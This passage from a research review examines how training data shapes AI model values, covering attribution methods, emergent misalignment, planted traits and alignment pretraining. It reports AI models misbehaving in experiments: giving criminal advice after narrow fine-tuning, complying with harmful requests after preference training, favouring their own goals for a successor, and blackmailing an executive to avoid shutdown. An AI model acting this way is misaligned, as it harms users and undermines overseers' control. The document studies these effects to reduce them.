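The last step matters when a model already writes much like the training text. Suppose a cautious forum reply scores 5.0 and the model's own answer to the same question scores 4.8, while another reply scores 3.0 and the model's answer to that question scores 0.5. The dot product ranks the first reply higher, but the model has more to learn from the second, which has the larger projection difference (2.5 compared with 0.2). For a pretraining page, an investigator could give the model a thread's opening question and compare its continuation with what the nine strangers wrote.

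The table gives Kowal and colleagues' timings for 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

The two slower times don't include computing the inverse Hessian. At these rates and on the same hardware, scoring the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would take a little over two years with the dot product and 46 years with influence functions. Web documents are often longer than fine-tuning examples, so the real times would probably be higher.

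The scores are safest to compare between texts on the same subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran 20 sets of training data, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness each, through Qwen 2.5 7B before fine-tuning it. Within a subject, the dishonesty score rose with the level of wrongness (median correlation 0.80), but no single cut-off separated the more wrong sets from the less wrong ones across all four subjects. An investigator could therefore compare two family-advice forums, but if a tax forum scored higher for caution than a family-advice forum, the difference might only reflect how people write about tax.

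### Testing the scores on emergent misalignment

Most tests of these methods use emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the finding to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting.

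In the paper's explanation, which resembles the persona selection view, a malicious character from pretraining makes bad advice more probable. Strengthening that character therefore reduces the loss during fine-tuning, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. The "toxic persona" feature was more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. It also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the main test. Emergent misalignment is a good test for tracing methods because researchers know which examples are bad and can retrain quickly.

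Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained malicious opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how "evil" its answers were. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the model less evil, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For insecure code, training on all the data gave an evil score of about 1%, while training only on the examples with the most influence gave about 10%.

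The two faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as malicious opinions do, but became unreliable for the mathematics mistakes. The plain dot product sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is probably because the formula drops the query, which amounts to assuming that what a model learns from any example carries over to the test questions in the same way. Text containing a wrong sum doesn't look malicious, and its activations are a poor guide to how training on it will change answers about revenge.

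Kowal and colleagues compared influence functions with Concept Influence on one of the fine-tuned model's answers. Asked about getting revenge, the model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. They grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and looked for the groups that most influenced the answer. Influence functions returned groups about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence returned groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which came almost entirely from the bad half of the data. For an assistant's reply about lending to a brother, using Concept Influence instead of influence functions might separate cautious pages from pages that only mention loans.

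They also tried OpenAssistant, a human-written dataset of more than 10,000 branching conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5% of examples, as ranked by the dot product, gave the same instruction score but an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data. The differences in evil score are also small on a scale that runs to 100.

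Some bad training examples affect a model more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that share. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They trained twelve models for each condition, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

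Paulo and colleagues could not establish what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, whereas scores from different models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negatively for career and education advice. Filtering Olmo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a smaller effect. A ranking of communities computed on an open model may therefore be a poor guide to a commercial assistant, even one trained on the same text.

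The subject on which a trait appears is also weak evidence about where the model learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates in the different models fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

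Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 54%. Models flattered people at about the same rate on new subjects as on the training subject, so an assistant that flatters people about family loans could have learned to do so from answers about law.

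### A harmful habit traced to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused these requests on their own, but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

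The researchers collected 150 requests of this kind that the model refused before DPO and accepted after it. They ran both replies through the earlier version of the model and averaged the difference in activations:

b = average of [a(reply after DPO) − a(reply before DPO)]

For each preference pair in the training data, they computed a similar difference:

d = a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply)

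They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and d, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This measure is close to a projection difference, but it uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected one refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

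The DPO dataset has about 378,000 pairs. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies by 63% on 120 separate requests from real users, with no loss on the tests of mathematics and instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs instead reduced harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Ranking the data with the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as judge. Both of those methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

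The replies in the dataset came from 20 language models. Goodfire found that four of them supplied a disproportionate share of the problematic replies, and leaving out those four reduced harmful replies by 84%. Like the claim "the forum made the assistant cautious", this finding attributes a behaviour to a group of sources, and Goodfire tested it by removing that group. The sources here are models instead of communities, and removing them also removed their harmless replies, so something else about their writing may have contributed. Still, few attributions of unintended behaviour have this much support.

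The task was easier than tracing a value because the researchers knew when the behaviour appeared, had the model from just before and just after, and could recognise it by checking whether the model complied. If an assistant's caution about money developed gradually during pretraining, it has no clear starting point.

Researchers can also inspect preference data before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that differ most between preferred and rejected replies. In Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data, these features suggested that training would weaken safeguards, and a model trained on the data was easier to trick into harmful answers. They also rewrote the training replies for 5% of prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, and the trained model showed it too. Steering during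 training usually suppressed the planted trait, while deleting the tokens that expressed it worked less reliably for broad traits.

### Predicting how values will change

If directions capture values, it should be possible to predict from a dataset which values a model will express more after training on it. The researchers who ranked Olmo 3's values at each stage of training tried this. They took a direction for each of the 265 values from the sample answers in their test, and represented each training example by the change it seemed to encourage, such as the difference between the preferred and rejected replies. The prediction was:

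predicted change in a value = average over examples of (value's direction · example's change)

The researchers compared the predicted order of the changes with the real one for several models. Most correlations were positive, but they call their results somewhat inconclusive. Refusal affects so many values that a method that detected only a change in refusal would often do nearly as well, though their predictions sometimes beat what refusal alone could explain. The directions for the values differed mainly along two lines, from safe to unsafe and from emotion to logic. A method that mostly detects those two differences has little chance of separating loyalty to a brother from kindness in general.

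Ordinary text embeddings, which don't use the trained model, predicted changes from supervised fine-tuning better than activations did. Activations worked better for preference training and for narrow datasets. For example, embeddings of faulty code captured only that it was programming text, so they didn't predict that training on it would weaken safety-related values. Activations partly predicted this change.

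The method also failed on a dataset of conversations about harmlessness. The preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that the model would become safer, but it became less safe. The calculation left out the model's own replies, which would have been much safer than the preferred ones. For the same reason, training an already cautious assistant on a mildly cautious forum could make it less cautious.

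Using just 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the values were probably spread throughout the data. If so, an investigator could estimate a forum's average score from a sample of its pages with little computation, but would probably rarely find a few pages responsible for a value. Some example will also rank first for any behaviour, so the top result may not explain it. After DPO, Olmo 3 tended to go along with a user's delusions. The highest-ranked training pair favoured compliance and the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal, but the ranking doesn't explain why the model ended up complying.

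### Which web text lies behind a misaligned persona?

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace misaligned characters back to pretraining. They used four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to general questions between 17% and 35% of the time, while the copies trained on good advice almost never did.

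The researchers then ran both copies on 44 prompts and compared how active each sparse autoencoder feature was:

shift = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy

Comparing two fine-tuned copies cancels out features that became more active only because of the subject of the training data, such as medicine. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to remove a chatbot's restrictions became more active, while those for refusal and empathy became less active. From the 200 largest increases for each subject, Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 features per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, and steered with each. Of the 126 features, 25 produced coherent misaligned answers. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked.

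The strongest effect came from a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" chatbot. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, more than the harmful advice had. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never had such an effect. Reducing a feature in an already misaligned copy of Gemma 2 lowered the share of misaligned answers to about 1%. These features therefore control the behaviour, at least in models of this size.

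Their ranking of a million web documents, described earlier, scored each document by each feature's average activation, in effect a dot product, and took up to eight days per model. Besides the villains, political blogs and accounts of abuse, the top documents included stories of domination, mocking reviews and texts about getting around restrictions. Some features responded more to tone than to subject, and no single topic made up more than 10% of their top documents. A few adult pages also ranked very high, some apparently because advertisements on such sites urge the reader to act at once.

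The researchers next tested whether training on the documents would produce the behaviour. For each of three features, they took the 50,000 highest-ranked documents, had a model write a matching user request for each, and kept the 1,000 pairs that scored highest for misalignment. GPT-4o-mini tidied the documents without changing their content or tone. In a separate version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the highest rates for Gemma 3.

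| Change to Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Steering with the "evil chatbot" feature | 62.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuning on tidied web documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs based on the documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. The synthetic pairs worked better, including across models. After Gemma 2 was trained on pairs based on documents that had activated Gemma 3's feature, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned. It isn't clear whether the human-written documents failed because they don't read like replies to a question or because people wrote them.

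*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives a reason to suspect the mismatch between human writing and the model's own. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on human-written faulty code and poor answers, it became misaligned only as it became incoherent, and harmless human-written data had nearly the same effect. The toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed. After GPT-4o slightly reworded four of the datasets, training on them caused less incoherence and misalignment. A finished assistant may simply adapt badly when it is suddenly trained on human prose.

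If so, Vetter and colleagues' negative result is only weak evidence about pretraining, in which a model learns from human prose from the start. Stories about villains could have created the character even though they fail to activate it in an assistant. But the success of the synthetic pairs doesn't show that the stories created it. GPT-4o-mini wrote those pairs, and they may only have activated a character that the tested model had learned from something else.

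### What a match between a feature and a text can establish

When a feature responds strongly to a document, the document contains something that the model represents with that feature. This shows a resemblance, but the model may never have trained on the document. A feature for caution, for example, would also respond to a cautious letter that someone wrote this morning.

Vetter and colleagues add to this problem by using a substitute corpus. The four models' developers also relied heavily on web crawls, so the models very probably trained on fan pages about villains. It is reasonable to conclude that such text could have shaped the features, but not to name a particular fan site as a source.

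The ranking also doesn't account for quantity, just as the average scores in the map of Olmo 3's training data didn't. Many weak examples together may have contributed more to a feature than the few documents at the top of the list.

The highest-ranked text may also oppose the trait, as when forum members quote a writer they disagree with. One of the passages that most strongly activated GPT-4o's toxic persona feature comes from a news report on the Ernies, awards that shame Australian public figures for sexist remarks. The report quotes the remarks to record the criticism of them.

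Fine-tuning provides some evidence that the matched documents affect the features. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, and the intended feature became more active in 21 cases. In eight of those, it was among the 200 features that increased most. So the documents can strengthen an existing feature, but this doesn't show that similar documents created it.

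An investigator could avoid the substitute corpus by using Olmo 3, whose own training data is public. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest where in that data to look. The direction for "evil" reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so most of the text that refined them came later. Particular communities could therefore have influenced what a trait came to include, even if none was necessary for the trait to form. To test this, researchers would have to remove the matched documents before pretraining, or add more of them, which Vetter and colleagues didn't have the computing budget to do.

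## Experiments that add or withhold a source

The most direct way to test whether a source can change a model's values is to train a model on it and measure the effect. Because the researchers choose the text, they know the cause in advance, and a good tracing method should find it. Such experiments have repeatedly changed models' values. In most of them, though, language models wrote much of the text, and it was far more concentrated than a forum's pages are in a web crawl.

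### Subreddits, 4chan and Wikipedia volunteers

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about equal size. Three collections came from subreddits (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political) and three from news outlets (left, right and centrist). They then measured each model's politics with the political compass test, whose social score runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

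Training RoBERTa on left-leaning subreddits moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, though generally toward the political leaning of the training text. On average, training on subreddits changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60, while training on news changed it by 0.64. Training on neutral text can also shift scores on this test, so the non-political subreddits are an important control. Because each political collection pools many subreddits, the result applies to one side of politics and not to a single community.

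Li and colleagues tested a single forum, 4chan, by including its text from the start of pretraining. They used about 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text, so a 10% share of 4chan meant about 2 billion tokens. The largest share they tested was 25%. The forum's effect wasn't proportional to its share. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, models trained with about 10% 4chan text produced the least toxic output, and larger shares made the output more toxic again. They didn't add an equal amount of text from a milder forum for comparison, so some of the effect could come from training on more text, or on more forum posts of any kind.

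*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) comes closest to testing a small community's influence. It examines the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The study covers 125 of the group's edits on 115 pages. Gnauck is a member of the group.

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the edits and another on 118 random Wikipedia passages. The first copy had a perplexity of 8.4 on the edits and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 before any fine-tuning. The researchers describe the test text as held out, but they also report testing each copy on the same two sets of passages used for fine-tuning, so some of the first copy's improvement is probably memorisation.

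They also trained copies on all 236 passages and applied MAGIC, a method that estimates the effect of removing a document by working backward through every step of a training run. For 80 questions about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's policy on eggs, the ten most influential passages in each of five runs all came from the volunteers' edits. For 90 questions about the same organisations' branches, menus or revenue, four to six of the ten did, as expected by chance. In every run, MAGIC also correctly ranked the effects of leaving out five subsets of the passages.

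This is good evidence that attribution can work in a very small training run, but much weaker evidence about the volunteers. The other passages were about unrelated subjects, so an egg producer's account of its own cages might have ranked just as high. Brazilek and colleagues suggest testing animal-welfare text by other writers. They also note that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot says.

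They nevertheless argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, where they expect the effect to be only two to five times weaker. They base this estimate on the sizes of different models' pretraining corpora, but they measured the effect in fine-tuning runs where the edits were half or all of the text. If the 118 passages averaged 200 tokens and a large model saw each one nine times among 15 trillion tokens, the edits would supply about one token in 70 million. The edits may have had some effect, but these experiments can't show that it is large enough to measure.

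### Learning a subject or learning a view

A model can become better at predicting text about animal welfare without caring more about animals. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tried to separate the two. They wrote 50 questions with two answers each, one favouring animal welfare and the other acknowledging the concern but reaching a different conclusion. Both answers use nearly the same vocabulary about animals. The measure is:

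preference score = average log probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B each preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's average score was 0.774, so a typical token in the pro-welfare answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the other answer.

The training text was 1,000 pairs of passages, each passage about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair describe the same situation but differ in one feature of the writing. For example, one mentions a "moral duty" to free trapped animals where the other mentions a "protocol". For each of ten features, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows how much higher the preference score was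 for the copies trained with the feature.

| Feature of the writing | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (unclear) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (unclear) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
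| First person | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but not from text that describes a scene. This fits the results for moral vocabulary well but those for certainty less well. In one of their examples, the more certain passage states that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped, which is not a view about how to treat animals. The effect of certainty also almost disappeared in the larger model.

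Most of the fine-tuned Llama copies ended up less favourable to animals than the original. Training on passages with emotion words lowered the score to 0.656, and training on passages without them lowered it to 0.485, so the emotion words mainly made the drop smaller. Training on moral vocabulary raised the score above the original's, to 0.891. If forum text works the same way, a hundred posts calling it wrong to lend to a brother could have more effect than a hundred that only describe what happened to the money. The researchers leave open whether these effects also occur in pretraining.

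Two earlier versions of their experiment failed. The first used MAGIC, but its estimates shrank toward zero as the researchers added more pairs, and the largest ones changed sign. Passages that differ in one feature have almost identical gradients, so the remaining differences were mostly noise from the order of training. The second measured perplexity, which seemed to show strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging, but those effects nearly vanished once both passages in each pair used the same words about animals. The improvement in perplexity from the Wikipedia edits may also reflect vocabulary more than values.

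The same attribution method picked out the volunteers' edits when the other text was on a different subject, but failed when two texts shared a subject and differed only in how they were written. Two family-advice forums that disagree about lending would fall between these cases.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of these experiments in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They used ordinary data for one model. For another, they removed text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. For others, they added documents written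 by language models, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or its own. The documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on these questions when the prompt told the model it was an AI. "At the end" means the documents made up half of a final billion tokens of pretraining.

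| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The documents about good behaviour and those about bad behaviour had the same format and nearly the same length, so the contrast between their effects is strong evidence that the content mattered. The researchers wrote so many documents for each question that the training resembles coaching for the test. But on 1,503 further questions, for which they wrote no documents, adding documents about good behaviour throughout still lowered the rate from 40% to 6% before post-training. These questions concern similar dangers, so the result shows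 generalisation within one subject. General personality traits such as extraversion hardly changed.

Of these experiments, the model trained without text about AI comes closest to testing a removal effect, because the researchers removed text that people had actually put on the web. The result suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's choices worse. But the removed text covered a whole subject, from novels to safety research, so the experiment can't show which community was responsible.

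Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Olmo 3 7B, which never trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time with the same prompt, so we can't tell from a low rate whether a model trained on such text.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on much more capable Anthropic models of undisclosed size. They continued training a pretrained model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. They then gave it ordinary training on conversations. In one of their tests, the model is working as a company's email assistant when it learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The trained model resorted to blackmail 19%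 of the time, compared with 65% for a model that skipped the documents.

The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate comparison, 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues got only weak results from fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The results may differ because Anthropic's stories narrated the characters' reasons and feelings, while most of the text in the rewritten novels was about other things. The models also differed greatly in ability. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain, and they don't report a comparison with an equal amount of unrelated fiction.

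Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped in conversational training. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of the more direct examples. How closely training text resembles a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much the text affects it.

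Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI systems. The success of their stories doesn't establish this. Training on cautious threads could make an assistant more careful with money regardless of what had made it careless. To test the explanation, they would have to remove the science fiction from the training data and train the model again.

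### How much survives post-training

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the effect of adding examples of good behaviour remained after post-training. Before post-training, the model given these examples throughout made misaligned choices 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Afterwards, the gap was 28.6 points, about 80% of its original size, or 21.7 points, about 60%, when the prompt didn't mention AI. Post-training used Olmo 3's fine-tuning conversations and a similar set of preference pairs, but no reinforcement learning.

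Bad examples left the finished model less misaligned than the ordinary one when they were added throughout training, but more misaligned when they were added at the end. The first result resembles the finding that 4chan text left models less toxic after post-training. An investigator who knew only that a model had trained on stories of treacherous AI therefore couldn't predict whether the stories made the assistant more or less misaligned.

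Values learned from smaller amounts of text have proved more fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 generated documents (5 million tokens) that present concern for animals as something AI assistants naturally develop. The model scored 76.8% on a 26-question test of compassion toward animals. A copy trained on conversations about animals scored 40.4%, but its training data contained only 0.19 million tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the two scored 52.2% and 51.7%, respectively.

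The documents' advantage had disappeared, partly because the other model's score rose without any further text about animals. The test therefore probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. In another comparison, the researchers used documents about urban density, generated in the same way, as a control. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control model scored 44.8%. This difference of 10.9 percentage points is a fairer estimate of what the subject matter contributed.

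The content of post-training may matter as well as its amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been trained on 3,000 examples of text about compassion for animals. The model initially scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from a later version of the same test. It scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on 5,000 general requests and answers, but 65.2% after fine-tuning on 5,000 programming examples instead. When asked about wild horses overrunning a farm, the model trained on general requests discussed only the practicalities of culling, while the one trained on code also raised humane alternatives.

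Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with values because both involve advice and judgement. The general dataset may instead have made the model worse at answering any question. The model's score also fell, from 56% to 22%, on control questions, which check that a model doesn't show moral concern for things that can't feel. The researchers didn't include a model that had skipped the animal text, so they can't show how much of the lost compassion had come from that text.

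Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove these effects either. Kutasov and colleagues found that the advantage from documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, though that training pushed in the same direction as the documents. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data reduced the influence of values a reward model had inherited from its starting model, but that this influence could remain substantial even with very large amounts of data.

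These results are compatible if a value's survival depends on how much text the model learned it from and whether later training supports it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that timing could also explain the difference, because they added their documents after post-training, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### From chosen text to an ordinary forum

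The experiments are strong evidence that chosen text can change a model's values, sometimes by a lot and sometimes in ways that persist after post-training. They don't establish whether the family-advice forum did so. If the forum has 100,000 pages of 500 tokens each, and all of them reached Olmo 3's pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens, it supplied about 0.00085% of those tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Share of that stage of training |
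|---|---|---|
| Good AI behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% |
| Good AI behaviour, at the end | 0.5 billion | 50% |
| 4chan, at the 10% setting | about 2 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic's stories, used alone | 14 million | 100% |
| Documents about animals | 5 million | 100% |
| Family-advice forum | 50 million | 0.0008% |

The forum has more text than Anthropic's set of stories, but its share of training is less than a thousandth of the share taken up by the AI documents added throughout. A forum of this size could matter if a value depends on the total amount of text that supports it, but the forum alone probably has almost no effect if the value depends on that text's share of training. Tice and colleagues ask whether a fixed quantity of text is enough, but their experiment doesn't answer the question.

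Generated text can also repeat one message in thousands of forms, whereas forum members disagree, joke and change the subject. Generated text may carry traits of the model that wrote it, too. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models, the resulting documents produced compassion scores of 46.7%, 37.3% and 38.4%. An experiment that replaced a forum with generated threads expressing the same opinions might therefore measure the influence of the generator as well as the opinions.

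Many kinds of training text can produce some of the same changes in a model, so it is easy to attribute those changes to the wrong source. Arora and colleagues trained models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on preference pairs for 15 values, from honesty to deception, and all 15 made the models' language more humanlike and more validating of users. An investigator who had tested only the empathy pairs might have concluded that training on empathy in particular caused these changes.

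Adding text also measures a different effect from removing it. Extra threads from the forum might make a model more cautious even if removing the forum from the training data has no effect.

The missing experiment is to train models from the beginning with and without one forum's ordinary pages, then give them all the same post-training. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so five runs with the forum and five without would cost about $350,000. Even then, random variation between runs could easily hide the effect of a forum that makes up 0.0008% of the text. Removing a large group of similar forums would be more likely to produce a measurable change.

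## When deleting the traced data does not remove the trait

When Goodfire deleted the highest-ranked preference pairs and retrained OLMo 2, the model became much less likely to comply with harmful requests. Deleting traced data and retraining has mostly failed to remove broader habits, such as reassuring people or presenting both sides of an argument, which are closer to what people mean by an assistant's character. These tests deleted fine-tuning examples rather than forum pages, but the failures still matter for forums because a trait that survives the deletion of its apparent source may have come from another source or from many sources at once.

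### Seven traits in a small fine-tune

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven traits from a small version of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

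Rosser and Lee tested seven traits: using bold text, presenting both sides, mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling people their feelings are valid, and refusing risky requests while redirecting the user. They wrote 100 questions for each trait, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with four kinds of method. In the first, Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated how strongly it might encourage the trait. The second scored each example's activations with a probe trained to distinguish replies that Olmo 3 32B had written to show the trait from replies written to avoid it. The third checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the trait. The fourth used influence scores computed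 with EK-FAC. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model from the same starting point, and compared it with a model trained after randomly deleting the same number of examples.

For every trait except refusal, deleting the top-ranked examples generally did no better than deleting random ones. The most surprising result is that the retrained model told people their feelings were valid as often as before. About 0.2% of the examples (50 out of 25,000) combine the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a good ranking could have put all 50 among the 2,500 deleted examples.

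For one trait, presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted examples in stages, selected by Gemini's ratings. The trait declined as the data shrank, but deleting examples at random reduced it just as much.

Deleting the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks reduced that trait, but the retrained model had barely learned to be an assistant. It scored like the midtrained model on all the other traits too.

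Only 49% of the small fine-tune's answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3, and models that scored lower on this measure often showed less of the traits too. Throughout the experiment, a drop in a trait may therefore only mean that the model became a worse assistant. With 100 questions per trait, a small real effect would also be hard to detect.

By contrast, deleting the examples that the probe or Gemini ranked highest reduced refusal. A model trained only on coding problems didn't learn to refuse, but it did when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked quarter of the examples to its training data.

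### A control with a known source

Rosser and Lee tested their methods on data where they knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| How they chose the deletions | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
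|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Random deletion left the data half risky and half harmless, yet misalignment fell by a quarter, presumably because the model had less to train on. EK-FAC beat random deletion by less than two percentage points, and each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap could easily be chance. Without this comparison, EK-FAC would look moderately successful.

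EK-FAC also deleted more of the risky examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number deleted doesn't determine the result. EK-FAC may have missed the examples that cause the most misalignment, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

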